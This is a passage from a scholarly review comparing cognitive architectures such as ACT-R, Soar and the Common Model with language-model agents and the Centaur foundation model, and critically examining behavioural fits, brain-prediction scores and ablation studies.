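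Bello and Bringsjord argue that this suggestion reveals a disagreement the consensus had hidden. Each of ACT-R's buffers holds one chunk, whereas Soar's working memory has no size limit, so far more of Soar's contents would be conscious at any moment. One could count every ACT-R fact above some level of activation as conscious, but people seem to see much more at once than the usual working memory limit of three to five items. Laird suggested to Bello that conscious thought in Soar might correspond to processing in substates. But ACT-R has no substates, so the line between conscious and unconscious processing would fall in different places in the two architectures.

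Bello and Bringsjord consider several defenses of leaving consciousness out of the model. One is that researchers don't agree about it. Bello and Bringsjord answer that researchers don't agree about working memory either, and the model includes that. Another is that consciousness belongs to a higher level than the architecture. They answer that the architecture, together with knowledge and skills, is supposed to be enough for the higher levels, and consciousness is neither knowledge nor a skill. A third is that a model covering machines doesn't need to distinguish conscious from unconscious thought. They answer that the narrowness of conscious thought is a main reason why people's rationality is bounded.

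The omission alone doesn't invalidate the model, since nobody claims that the model is complete. The disagreement about working memory is more serious, because the other modules communicate through it. ACT-R and Soar both have a working memory, but they differ in how much it holds, how long it holds it, and whether rules can examine all of it at once. At that level of detail, there is no common model of working memory to compare an AI system with.

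Their second objection is that Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom match up the boxes and arrows of three diagrams without proving that the architectures are equivalent. ACT-R represents facts as chunks, Soar as triples (an object, an attribute and a value) and Sigma as predicates with functions. Bello and Bringsjord propose a minimal test. Any humanlike system should be able to represent the fact that a number multiplied by one is unchanged. Let *φ*<sub>A</sub>, *φ*<sub>So</sub> and *φ*<sub>Si</sub> be the statements of this fact in ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. If the three have converged, then for any mathematical structure *U*,

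*φ*<sub>A</sub> is true in *U* if and only if *φ*<sub>So</sub> is, and if and only if *φ*<sub>Si</sub> is.

Alternatively, one could show that each statement is provable from each of the others.

They anticipate the reply that cognitive architectures are as flexible as programming languages, so any one can be programmed to do whatever another can. They answer that no general procedure can determine whether two programs in different languages compute the same function. That is true, but someone could still prove that two particular programs compute the same function.

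The larger problem is that Bello and Bringsjord's theorems don't test for a shared architecture. A proof would show that three notations can express the same fact, but ACT-R might still take half a second to retrieve that fact while Soar used it at once. As Anderson argued about mental images, a representation has no consequences for behaviour until someone specifies the processes that use it. To bear on the Common Model, a proof would have to satisfy the mapping condition, with steps in one architecture corresponding to steps in the other. Bello and Bringsjord are still right that similar diagrams are poor evidence, and their warning applies even more strongly to diagrams of AI agents.

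### Above the architecture

Hinrichs and Forbus (2017), in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds*, question whether the model describes anything distinctively human. They wouldn't be surprised if many other mammals also followed the power law of practice, although they know of little direct evidence. If so, a model built around such regularities may fit other mammals as well as it fits people. They think much of what is interesting about human minds is in the software, meaning the kinds of knowledge, reasoning and learning that the architecture supports. They propose a dozen elements for a fuller model, including analogy, emotion, reflection and reasoning about other people's minds.

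This is compatible with the Common Model, since behaviour depends on both architecture and content. But it makes a match less significant. An AI system could share its architecture with a person, as a dog might, and still lack most of what distinguishes human thought. A language model might instead have a great deal of human content from its training text but a very different structure for using it.

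One of the missing elements is reflection, or thinking about one's own thinking. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) propose three changes that would add it without a new module. Each module would add information about its own state to working memory, for example that a retrieval had failed or that an answer felt close. Memory for past experiences would be separate from memory for facts. Working memory could also hold imagined situations, marked so that the system didn't mistake them for the real one.

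They illustrate the idea with the word game Wordle. A player retrieves "tripe" as a possible answer, along with information from her memory module that the word is uncommon. She searches her memory for a game in which it was the answer and finds none, but the word feels very familiar. She reasons that an uncommon word could be that familiar only if it had been an earlier answer, so she discards it. She uses the same cycle as for everything else, with only the addition of information about her own memory.

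Existing architectures agree less about these changes than about the original model. Only Soar has a separate memory for experiences. Soar and Sigma represent imagined situations in substates, while an ACT-R modeller has to mark them by convention. Two other architectures, MIDCA and CLARION, put metacognition in special modules that monitor the rest of the system. The proposal is therefore no longer a report of what designers already agree on, but an argument about what a humanlike mind needs, which human data could confirm or refute.

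Rosenbloom and colleagues map theories of consciousness onto the model without changing it. Global neuronal workspace theory, a version of global workspace theory tied to the brain, fits working memory fairly easily. Recurrent processing theory holds that feedback within a brain region produces experience and that wider feedback makes its contents reportable. Rosenbloom and colleagues place the local feedback inside modules such as declarative memory and the wider feedback in working memory. They treat predictive processing in a similar way, although the model has no explicit mechanism for prediction. They set aside a theory about the branches of individual neurons because it is too fine-grained for the model.

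The mapping shows where a conscious mind with this architecture might do its conscious processing, if one of the theories is right, but it doesn't answer Bello and Bringsjord's objection. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole. To map it, Rosenbloom and colleagues rely on *problem spaces*, the sets of states a system can move through by applying operators. Problem spaces are central to Soar and Sigma but not to ACT-R, so the architectures differ on consciousness, as Bello and Bringsjord said they would.

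### From rules to language agents

The best-known attempt to describe language-model agents in these terms is Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, whose framework goes by the name CoALA. They begin with an analogy between language models and rules. Condition-action rules originated as a way to rewrite strings of symbols, so that a rule might replace XYZ with XWZ. A language model also changes strings. Given a text *X*, it can add any of many continuations *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, so each possible step has the form

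*X* → *X* *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, with probability *P*(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *X*).

A language model can be described as a rule that takes a text and adds a likely continuation. For example, it turns "27 + 48 =" into "27 + 48 = 75" with high probability. Sumers and colleagues infer that the control structures researchers developed for rules might also suit language models. This analogy has been a useful guide to engineering, but it is too loose to show a shared architecture, because a giant table of texts and continuations would fit the same description.

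In CoALA, the language model is one component of a larger system. An agent managing the shopper's budget might keep her goals and latest bank balance in working memory, past conversations in episodic memory and facts about her bills in semantic memory. Its procedural memory consists of its program code and the language model's weights. On each cycle, the agent retrieves information and reasons about it, proposes one or more actions, evaluates them and carries one out. The action may be external, such as sending an email, or may write to long-term memory. Soar inspired much of this design.

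Later work has repeated the comparison with less care. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) matches the Common Model's declarative memory to a typical agent's memory, perception and motor control to its tools, the selection of goals and plans to its planning component, and the rule-driven cycle to its control flow, and describes the components as mapping "closely". But the Common Model has no planning component, and one of its assumptions is that a mind doesn't need one, so an agent with a separate planner conflicts with the model on that point. The mapping also has no counterpart for working memory, the hub of the human design.

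### The assumptions one by one

The bare model in this table is a trained language model answering a single request, with no agent system around it.

| Assumption | Bare language model | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Modules share information through working memory | Partly: the context holds the current text, but nothing outlasts the call | Yes, if the loop keeps its state between calls |
| Declarative and procedural memory are separate | Not by design: the weights hold facts and skills together | Partly: notes are separate from code, but the weights still supply both facts and skills |
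| Each cycle selects one action | In a thin sense: each pass selects one token | Depends on the designer: a call can produce one action or several |
| Memories hold symbol structures with metadata | Symbols go in and come out, with lists of numbers in between | Yes: text, code and records, sometimes with scores for age or importance |
| The system learns as it acts | No lasting change | Yes, if it saves notes or skills, but often by a deliberate step |

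**Working memory.** Sumers and colleagues describe bare language models as stateless because they keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent's working memory persists across calls. Its program builds each prompt from part of that memory and stores the model's output back in it, so retrieval, reasoning and tools all exchange information there. This is close to the Common Model's description of working memory. But the Common Model's assumption sets no limit on capacity, so an agent that recalls every word of a long document satisfies it as well as a person who forgets a digit does.

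**Separate stores.** An agent's notes and its code are easy to tell apart. But when the budget agent needs the sum of seven and eight, it usually gets it from the language model's weights, not from a file. Sumers and colleagues classify the weights as procedural memory, although much of what they contain is factual. The agent therefore has a separate declarative memory for what it has recorded and a mixed store for almost all its prior knowledge. Diagrams of the agent cannot show whether training separates facts from procedures within the weights.

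**In the Common Model, each cognitive cycle selects one action.** A language model on its own works much like this, since each pass processes the text in parallel and ends in the choice of one token. But an action in the Common Model makes a meaningful change, such as storing a sum, and a single token may be only "the". In an agent, a cycle is usually a whole call to the model, which may write pages of reasoning before it acts. The same sequence of events can therefore count as one cycle or thousands, so anyone who claims that an agent fits this assumption needs to specify what counts as a cycle. The Common Model's figure of 50 ms per cycle doesn't settle this, because Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom propose it only for people.

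**Symbol structures.** An agent's saved records are symbol structures in a plain sense. Some agents also attach metadata that affect retrieval. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town, each character retrieves memories by how recent, important and relevant they are. The language model on its own is harder to classify. West and colleagues allow a chunk to be a list of numbers if it can be unpacked into its parts. If the numbers inside a language model encode "seven and eight make fifteen" in such a form, the model may satisfy the Common Model's assumption. Only experiments on the network can settle whether they do.

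**Learning during use.** In the Common Model, learning is a side effect of acting. A shopper, for example, remembers a price without deciding to. In CoALA, learning is an action that the agent selects, so the agent may do the same task twice and save nothing. Other agents learn more automatically. Fan and Lan describe SkVM, which monitors how its skills perform, rewrites those that fail, and turns reliable ones into ordinary code that runs without the language model. This resembles how practice speeds up a person's skill, though the mechanism is very different from ACT-R's or Soar's.

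Fan and Lan looked for such correspondences in 42 specialised systems collected up to July 2026. They rated each one for its relation to the older architecture, from documented descent to mere resemblance, and for its depth, from a shared label to a control process that improves with experience. Several memory systems reached the top level of depth when compared with ACT-R, because they learn from results what to store or retrieve. But none of the reviewed systems combined activation, retrieval time and the choice of action in one process, as ACT-R does.

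They found a similar gap for Soar. Some agents classify their errors and look up a remedy, others try out a solution on a separate branch that they can undo, and others change their later behaviour after a failure. No reviewed system linked a specific kind of impasse to a protected substate and then compiled the solution into a rule containing only the conditions the solution depended on. The exact ratings may change because they are provisional and come from a single coder. The gap matters for a comparison with people because regularities in human behaviour often depend on these connections between mechanisms. For example, the fan effect follows from ACT-R's link between associations and retrieval time, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in an agent that searches a database.

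The resemblances that do exist are also limited as evidence for a shared architecture, because designers may have borrowed them from psychology. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that there are too many possible agents to search by brute force, so designers should use cognitive models as templates. Agents built this way will match the templates whether or not people work that way. Fan and Lan report that many of the correspondences they found look like independent convergence, which would be more informative, but designers can absorb ideas from psychology without citing them.

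Some designers copy what human minds do without aiming for the same structure. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) describes an agent that imitates activities such as planning, reflecting and dreaming, driven by a regular "heartbeat". The system can add, remove or swap its modules according to how well they perform. An architecture is by definition the part that stays fixed, so the only candidate here is the mechanism that changes the modules. The agent could imitate all these activities while sharing almost no structure with the Common Model.

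### Hybrids with Soar and ACT-R

A more direct way to make a system fit the model is to build it on an architecture that already does. *CogRec* (2025) describes a product recommender in which Soar makes the decisions. When Soar reaches an impasse, it queries a language model for advice, and chunking turns the advice into a permanent rule. The system can therefore retain what it learns during use in a way the language model can't.

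It also creates a problem, because chunking cannot trace a language model's reasoning the way it traces Soar's own. Unless the advice comes with reasons Soar can use, Soar has little basis for deciding how general the rule should be. For example, a rule learned from recommending an umbrella to one customer on a rainy day might apply to every customer, or to every day.

Other hybrids use the language model to write the rules in advance. In *NL2GenSym*, one language model writes rules, Soar runs them, and another language model reads the results and suggests corrections. The test problems involved measuring out a given amount of water with jugs of different sizes. The system produced working rules more than 86% of the time, and its solutions took 1.98 times as many decision cycles as the shortest possible ones. These figures don't measure whether people solve the problems in the same way. *NL2CA*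 (2025) comes closer to psychology by deriving rules from people's descriptions of their own experience and trying them in driving simulations. However, people often describe their reasoning wrongly, so the rules may not match what drivers do.

Robotics researchers have planned a similar division of labour. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a language model would translate between ordinary language and Soar's symbols and supply common-sense knowledge, while Soar would handle memory, reasoning and action. According to the paper, the researchers have so far done little to connect the language model to this particular agent.

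In all of these systems, the Soar part satisfies the Common Model because its designers built it to, and the language model is a source of knowledge that the Common Model doesn't describe. West and colleagues propose changing the Common Model to cover both. Connecting each module directly to a neural network would overwhelm the central rules, which can process only one thing at a time. They suggest adding a *middle memory* that collects the networks' predictions and lets the less active ones fade. An extra set of rules for each module would then select which predictions reach working memory. A frightening shape could interrupt the shopper's arithmetic because the rules for vision would also have access to predictions about emotion. The proposal is a design, and its value as a theory of people depends on whether it predicts anything that the simpler model doesn't.

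Siyu Wu and colleagues tried the reverse, looking for traces of ACT-R in a language model. According to *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), they gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, written records of ACT-R making decisions as an expert would. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the decisions from the numbers in the model's last layer. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 together with a classifier on the same decisions to see whether it could acquire ACT-R's knowledge. A successful prediction would show that the network had extracted enough information from the record to identify the decision. But because the record included ACT-R's steps, success would not show that the network had reached the decision by those steps itself.

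## Predicting human brain activity and behaviour

ACT-R's developers mostly compared their program with people one task at a time. Other researchers have made much larger comparisons, using brain scans of hundreds of people or records of millions of choices. In each case they reason that a framework earns support if it predicts human data better than its rivals do. For two frameworks, 1 and 2, the rule is

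odds on 1 after the data = odds on 1 before × *P*(data | 1)/*P*(data | 2).

If framework 1 assigns three times as much probability to a shopper's actual choices as framework 2 does, Bayes' rule triples the odds of framework 1 relative to framework 2. But the rule ranks only the frameworks a researcher has thought of. It also can't separate two frameworks that are only weakly equivalent, meaning that they produce the same outputs by different procedures. Both assign the same probability to the shopper's choices, so recording more choices doesn't help.

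### The Common Model and brain scans

To compare an architecture with a brain scan, researchers first have to assign each module to a part of the brain. Anderson and colleagues assigned ACT-R's goal and retrieval buffers to two regions of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and its manual buffer to the motor cortex. They assigned rule selection to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The basal ganglia receive signals from most of the cortex and send signals back through the thalamus, much as ACT-R's rules read all the buffers and then change them.

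In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested the Common Model as a theory of the brain's large-scale layout. They used functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, from 200 people doing seven tasks. They matched each of the model's components with a brain region that does a similar job, and used the model's links between components to predict which regions influence which.

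To test those predictions they used dynamic causal modelling, a method for estimating how brain regions affect one another. In its basic linear form, the equation is

*d***x**/*dt* = *A***x** + *C***u**.

Here **x** lists the activity in each region and **u** lists the inputs, such as a price tag appearing on a screen. *C* gives how strongly each input drives each region, and *A* gives how strongly each region influences the others. For example, if the entry in *A* from the declarative memory region to the working memory region is 0.3 per second and the first region's activity is 2, it pushes the second region's activity up by 0.6 per second. An architecture with no link between two components has a zero in the matching entry of *A*, so rival architectures have different patterns of zeros. Further equations convert neural activity into the slower change in blood oxygen that the scanner records.

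An architecture with more links can always fit the scans at least as well as one with fewer, since it can set the extra links to zero. Bayesian comparison corrects for this by scoring each architecture *m* on its average fit to the scans *y*, over all the connection strengths *θ* that seemed plausible beforehand:

*P*(*y* | *m*) = ∫ *P*(*y* | *θ*, *m*) *P*(*θ* | *m*) *dθ*.

A link that doesn't help explain the scans lowers the average. Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six layouts that neuroscientists had already proposed. Three were hierarchical, with regions arranged in levels, and three were hub-and-spoke, with one central region connected to the rest. They report that the Common Model "vastly outperforms" all six layouts on each task and on all seven combined.

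An architecture can win a Bayesian comparison by a vast margin without fitting the data closely. If we assume that one architecture is correct for everybody, we multiply the evidence from each person, so an advantage of only 1.1 to 1 per person becomes about 190 million to 1 across 200 people. The comparison also doesn't measure how much of the brain's activity the winning architecture leaves unexplained.

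Stocco's laboratory later repeated the comparison with people resting in the scanner, and the Common Model again did best. Another follow-up used Granger causality, which counts one brain region as influencing another if the past activity of both regions predicts the second's activity better than the second's past alone. This method builds a network from the data instead of comparing proposed models. The resulting network shared many links with the Common Model but also had some that the model lacks.

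The lack of a fixed list matters because six rivals are very few. Five regions have 20 possible one-way links between them, which gives about a million possible layouts. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who designed the Common Model, also co-wrote the 2021 paper. A team with another theory to defend might have chosen stronger rivals, though their involvement doesn't make the result wrong.

Choosing the regions in advance also means that the analysis tests the links between them but assumes what each region does. The same pattern of links would fit the scans just as well if the basal ganglia did something other than select actions. The scans also cannot show the 50 ms cycle, because blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond and the shopper can finish a whole sum in one second.

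Stocco and colleagues suggest that principles that could be used for AI also underpin the human brain. Their study supports the claim about the brain, but it didn't test an AI system, and human brain scans can't show whether a language model has the same architecture.

### Centaur

Research on Centaur has the opposite gap. It compares a machine with people on far more behaviour than any cognitive architecture has been tested on, but nobody designed the machine as a theory of the mind's parts. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as a single model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They see such a model as a first step towards the kind of unified theory that Newell wanted.

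Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, fine-tuned to predict the keys that people pressed in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, consists of text transcripts of 160 experiments, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did, for example that she pressed C for the right-hand slot machine and lost eight points. Fine-tuning left Llama's own weights fixed and adjusted a set of extra weights equal to 0.15% of the original number, so almost all of Centaur is a general model of text.

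Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Random guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58 (56%), and a set of specialised cognitive models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

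They also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Holding out participants and whole experiments protects against the danger Pitt and Myung described, that a flexible model will fit the noise in its training data. Centaur's gains over Llama are real, but its gains over the cognitive models are harder to interpret. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, the preprint of the same work, explain that they fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all the participants in the training data. Centaur's input includes everything a new participant has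 done so far, so its predictions can reflect that she is cautious or likes to switch, while a model with shared parameters is fitted to the average participant in these respects. For the task with three options, the researchers took the cognitive model's parameters from a similar task with two. The resulting score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 for guessing, so Centaur's large lead there is over a very weak baseline.

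Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. In a stricter test covering three experimental designs, Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it. On one slot-machine task, it earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player.

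Timings, as with the first graders' sums, could say more about procedure. Centaur, like any standard transformer, can't supply them directly, so Binz and colleagues used its uncertainty instead. If Centaur gives options the probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, its uncertainty is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

which is 0.69 for an even choice between two options and 0.33 when one of them has a probability of 90%. By Hick's law, people respond more slowly when entropy is higher. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variance in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'. These percentages include the part that comes from stable differences in speed, such as some people being slow throughout, so the differences between them tell us more than their size. They show that Centaur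 is uncertain where people hesitate. They don't show that it goes through more steps there.

### What Centaur uses to predict

Centaur might predict people's choices well because it represents the task as a participant does, or because it uses habits in which keys people press. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports experiments that separate the task from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when it was given no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the history was removed.

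Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. In one of these, participants learn which trees to plant in two gardens. Liu and Ding made three versions of each transcript:

- They removed the instructions and kept the description of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J.
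- They removed everything except the keys that the participant had pressed.

Centaur outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it always did significantly better with the original text, so it does use some of the information they removed.

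The order to answer J is the least convincing of these tests. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript after the order shows the participant pressing other keys as well. A human reader who had to guess the next key would soon ignore the order too. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) aptly describes Centaur as completing a story about somebody else doing an experiment. The paper adds that this task is the same whatever the story is about, and so denies that Centaur is a general model of many kinds of cognition.

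The version with only the keys is more damaging. Nobody can choose trees sensibly without seeing them, so a model that still predicts the choices must be using patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. People do have such habits, and a complete theory should include them. But if a model can beat the specialised models using these habits alone, beating them is poor evidence that it handles the task as people do.

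Newer work points to the same weakness. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to carry information about a person from one task to another. It improves on Centaur both on tasks included in its fine-tuning and on new ones, but less on the new ones, and Centaur shows a similar gap. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares four families of fine-tuned language models on newer experiments outside their training data. On several of these tasks, models from different families predict people about equally well, so we can't use the scores to determine which network is organised most like a mind.

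### Remembering 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur after its release. The university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and with the right prompt it responded in 1 ms. The 1 ms figure is presumably a response time that Centaur wrote as text, since a transformer's own speed depends on the hardware.

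The memory result is the more important one. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, in which people try to repeat lists of digits, so Centaur was trained on records of people reaching their memory limit. It predicted their answers in those experiments better than a specialised model did, even though it didn't have the limit itself.

The 256-digit test is fair even though no experiment in the training data used a list that long, because a cognitive architecture is supposed to cover such cases. ACT-R's activation equation gives a definite prediction for a list of any length, because forgetting follows from how its memory works. Centaur's context window keeps every digit, so only training on examples of people who forgot can make it imitate forgetting.

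*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the most basic mechanical limits of human cognition don't constrain the model. It also argues that Binz and colleagues didn't severely test Centaur on the particular effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. An average over millions of choices can hide a model's failure to predict these effects. Suppose only 5% of the trials test a theory, and on those trials people choose one of two options 90% of the time. A model that guessed on those trials would lose only about 0.02 on its overall score, while Centaur's average lead over the specialised models is 0.13. Roberts and Pashler's complaint about good fits applies here at a much larger scale.

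### Comparing mechanisms on one task

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) examine the mechanisms Centaur would need to do a task as people do. They chose the two-step task, which Binz and colleagues had used for both behaviour and brain data. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The participant then picks an alien on that planet, who may give her treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes gradually during the game.

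Psychologists use the task to separate two ways of learning. A *model-free* learner repeats actions that were rewarded, updating the value of each action much as ACT-R updates a rule's utility. A *model-based* learner works out where each ship is likely to go. If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the ship that usually reaches the better one is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the other is worth 0.38. After finding treasure on the planet a ship reaches less often, the model-free learner takes the same ship again, while the model-based learner switches to the ship that usually goes there. People show a mixture of both patterns, as did Centaur's simulated runs.

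Da Pelo and colleagues list the requirements for a humanlike mechanism and find that Centaur meets only one, the ability to keep information available between the first choice and the reward. Its memory has no humanlike capacity limit. They say it can't learn from each reward as people do, because its weights don't change during the task. They also say it has no explicit mechanism for combining the probabilities of the flights with the values of the planets.

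The point about capacity is hard to dispute, but the other two judgements go beyond the evidence. A network with fixed weights might still keep a running value for each ship in its activity and update it as it reads each result. It might also represent the flight probabilities in its activity, even though no engineer put them in. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network and intervene on what they found, because neither the network's design nor a good score shows whether it does these things.

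Da Pelo and colleagues' behavioural test is more persuasive. They gave other language models a description of the task's reward structure to look up, without fine-tuning them on people's choices, and these models fit those choices nearly as well as Centaur did. The team estimated these models' choice probabilities by sampling answers, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's directly, so the two fits aren't strictly comparable. If the result holds when both are measured the same way, a model needs very little that is specific to human minds to fit people's choices on this task.

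### What brain-prediction scores measure

Binz and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning on behaviour made Centaur's internal activity more like the brain's. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. While Centaur read a transcript of the same session, they recorded its activity as a list of numbers, **z**. They then looked for weights **w** that predict a brain region's response *y* as a weighted sum, by minimising

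Σ(*y* − **w**·**z**)² + *λ*|**w**|².

The second term keeps the weights small so that the sum doesn't fit noise. They fitted the weights on two blocks of scanning and tested them on a third, scoring them by the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Centaur scored higher than Llama at every layer they compared, and a standard cognitive model scored much lower.

The method comes from research on language. Da Pelo and colleagues recount that in 2021 Martin Schrimpf's team showed that transformers could account for a substantial share of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. Networks that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better. The team presented the networks as simplified approximations of some aspects of neural processing and didn't claim to have reconstructed the brain's mechanisms.

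Binz and colleagues repeated this kind of test with five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Fine-tuning improved the correlation by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013) and made no significant difference at any single layer. The preprint describes this as a marginal increase in alignment. The published version says the main aim was to show that fine-tuning preserved the alignment, which better describes so small an effect.

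A high score shows that a weighted sum of the network's activity can predict part of the brain's response, but the brain may use the information in that activity differently or not at all. For example, a person's brain responds differently to long and short sentences, and a network's activity also reflects the length of the text, so the two will correlate even if they process meaning differently. Successive brain scans also resemble each other, so if researchers test on moments close to those they trained on, a model that encodes only the passage of time can score well. These are reasons to compare each score with those of simple measures such as sentence length, and with that of an untrained network of the same design, as Binz and colleagues did.

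A cognitive model is also at a disadvantage because it might represent a decision with two or three numbers, whereas a language model provides thousands for the weighted sum to use. Binz and colleagues attribute Centaur's lead to the expressivity of its representations, but having more numbers could raise its score even if its procedure were no closer to the one people use.

Da Pelo and colleagues add evidence that a model can score highly without having much in common with the brain. On the same scans, they obtained high similarity from a language model that looked up information about the task and generated answers, and they didn't use the model's internal activity. They describe this as a different analysis, not a replication, so it doesn't show that Binz and colleagues' numbers are wrong. But it weakens the inference from similarity to a shared mechanism. Professor Jeffrey Bowers of the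 University of Bristol complains more broadly that research on neural networks often draws causal conclusions from correlations.

### From a prediction to a theory

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on its way to becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur specifies no mechanisms of thought and the same method could model any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. Lin (2025) draws a similar contrast in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*. ACT-R and Soar are built on particular assumptions about the mind's structure, while language models learn patterns of behaviour from text by mechanisms that remain partly opaque.

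Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. Their paper also gives an example of how a model that explains nothing can help researchers find an explanation. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved them. Binz and colleagues prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy. Its description was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three in the original study but worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

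They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts every approval equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable. Suppose the first and fourth experts approve product A, and all but the first approve product B. Equal counting favours B by 3 to 2, while the other strategy favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. A person who gives the second strategy more than 80% of the weight will tend to choose A. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and its assumptions about how people choose are easy to see.

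*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates much of this process. AI agents design experiments, run them on participants simulated by Centaur and write theories to explain the results. The paper then tests the theories against ten human experiments that were not used to produce them, and its main claim is that such theories can generalise to humans. Even if they do, this makes Centaur a useful tool for psychologists, but the claims about how people think are in the small models it helped to produce.

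Those small models can be shown to be wrong in ways that Centaur can't. The weighted average predicts that a person who gives more weight to reliable experts on one set of products will do the same on the next, and that changing which expert is most reliable will shift her choices in a particular direction. If she behaves differently, the theory has failed. If Centaur mispredicts her choices, its developers can add them to the training data without learning which part of the model was mistaken.

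## Comparing the internal organisation of language models and brains

A network that predicts people's choices as well as Centaur does may still be organised quite differently from a mind. Researchers can learn more about its organisation by disabling parts of it, because two networks that normally give the same answers may make different mistakes once parts are disabled. This also shows whether a network uses the information it carries, which brain-prediction scores can't show.

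Neurologists draw similar inferences from brain injuries. Some people with damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere lose most of their language but can still reason formally. This alone might only mean that language is more fragile than reasoning. But if damage somewhere else impairs reasoning and spares language, the two abilities can't depend on exactly the same parts. Neurologists call this pair of findings a *double dissociation*. They have to wait for patients who show it, whereas researchers can disable any part of a language model and then restore it. If damage separates the same abilities in a brain and a network, the two probably divide up their work in similar ways, though they may do each part through different steps.

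### Four kinds of task in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, including a version of Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Centaur was built. They used 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks of brain regions. The language tasks tested grammar and word meanings, and the formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. In a physical reasoning task, a model might have to say whether a rubber duck floats, and in a social reasoning task, it might have to say how someone feels after losing a competition.

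For each task, the researchers used between about 200 and 2,700 pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "132 − 129 =" (answer 3) and "130 − 129 =" (answer 1). They wanted to know which neurons cause the model to answer the two prompts differently. A neuron here is a single unit in the step that follows attention in each layer, and each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. Testing every neuron directly would mean replacing its activity and running the model again, over a million times for each pair.

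*Attribution patching* estimates all these results at once, from the model's activity on the two prompts and a calculation of how sensitive its answer is to each neuron. The score for a neuron is

(*z*<sub>original</sub> − *z*<sub>alternative</sub>) × ∂*L*/∂*z*,

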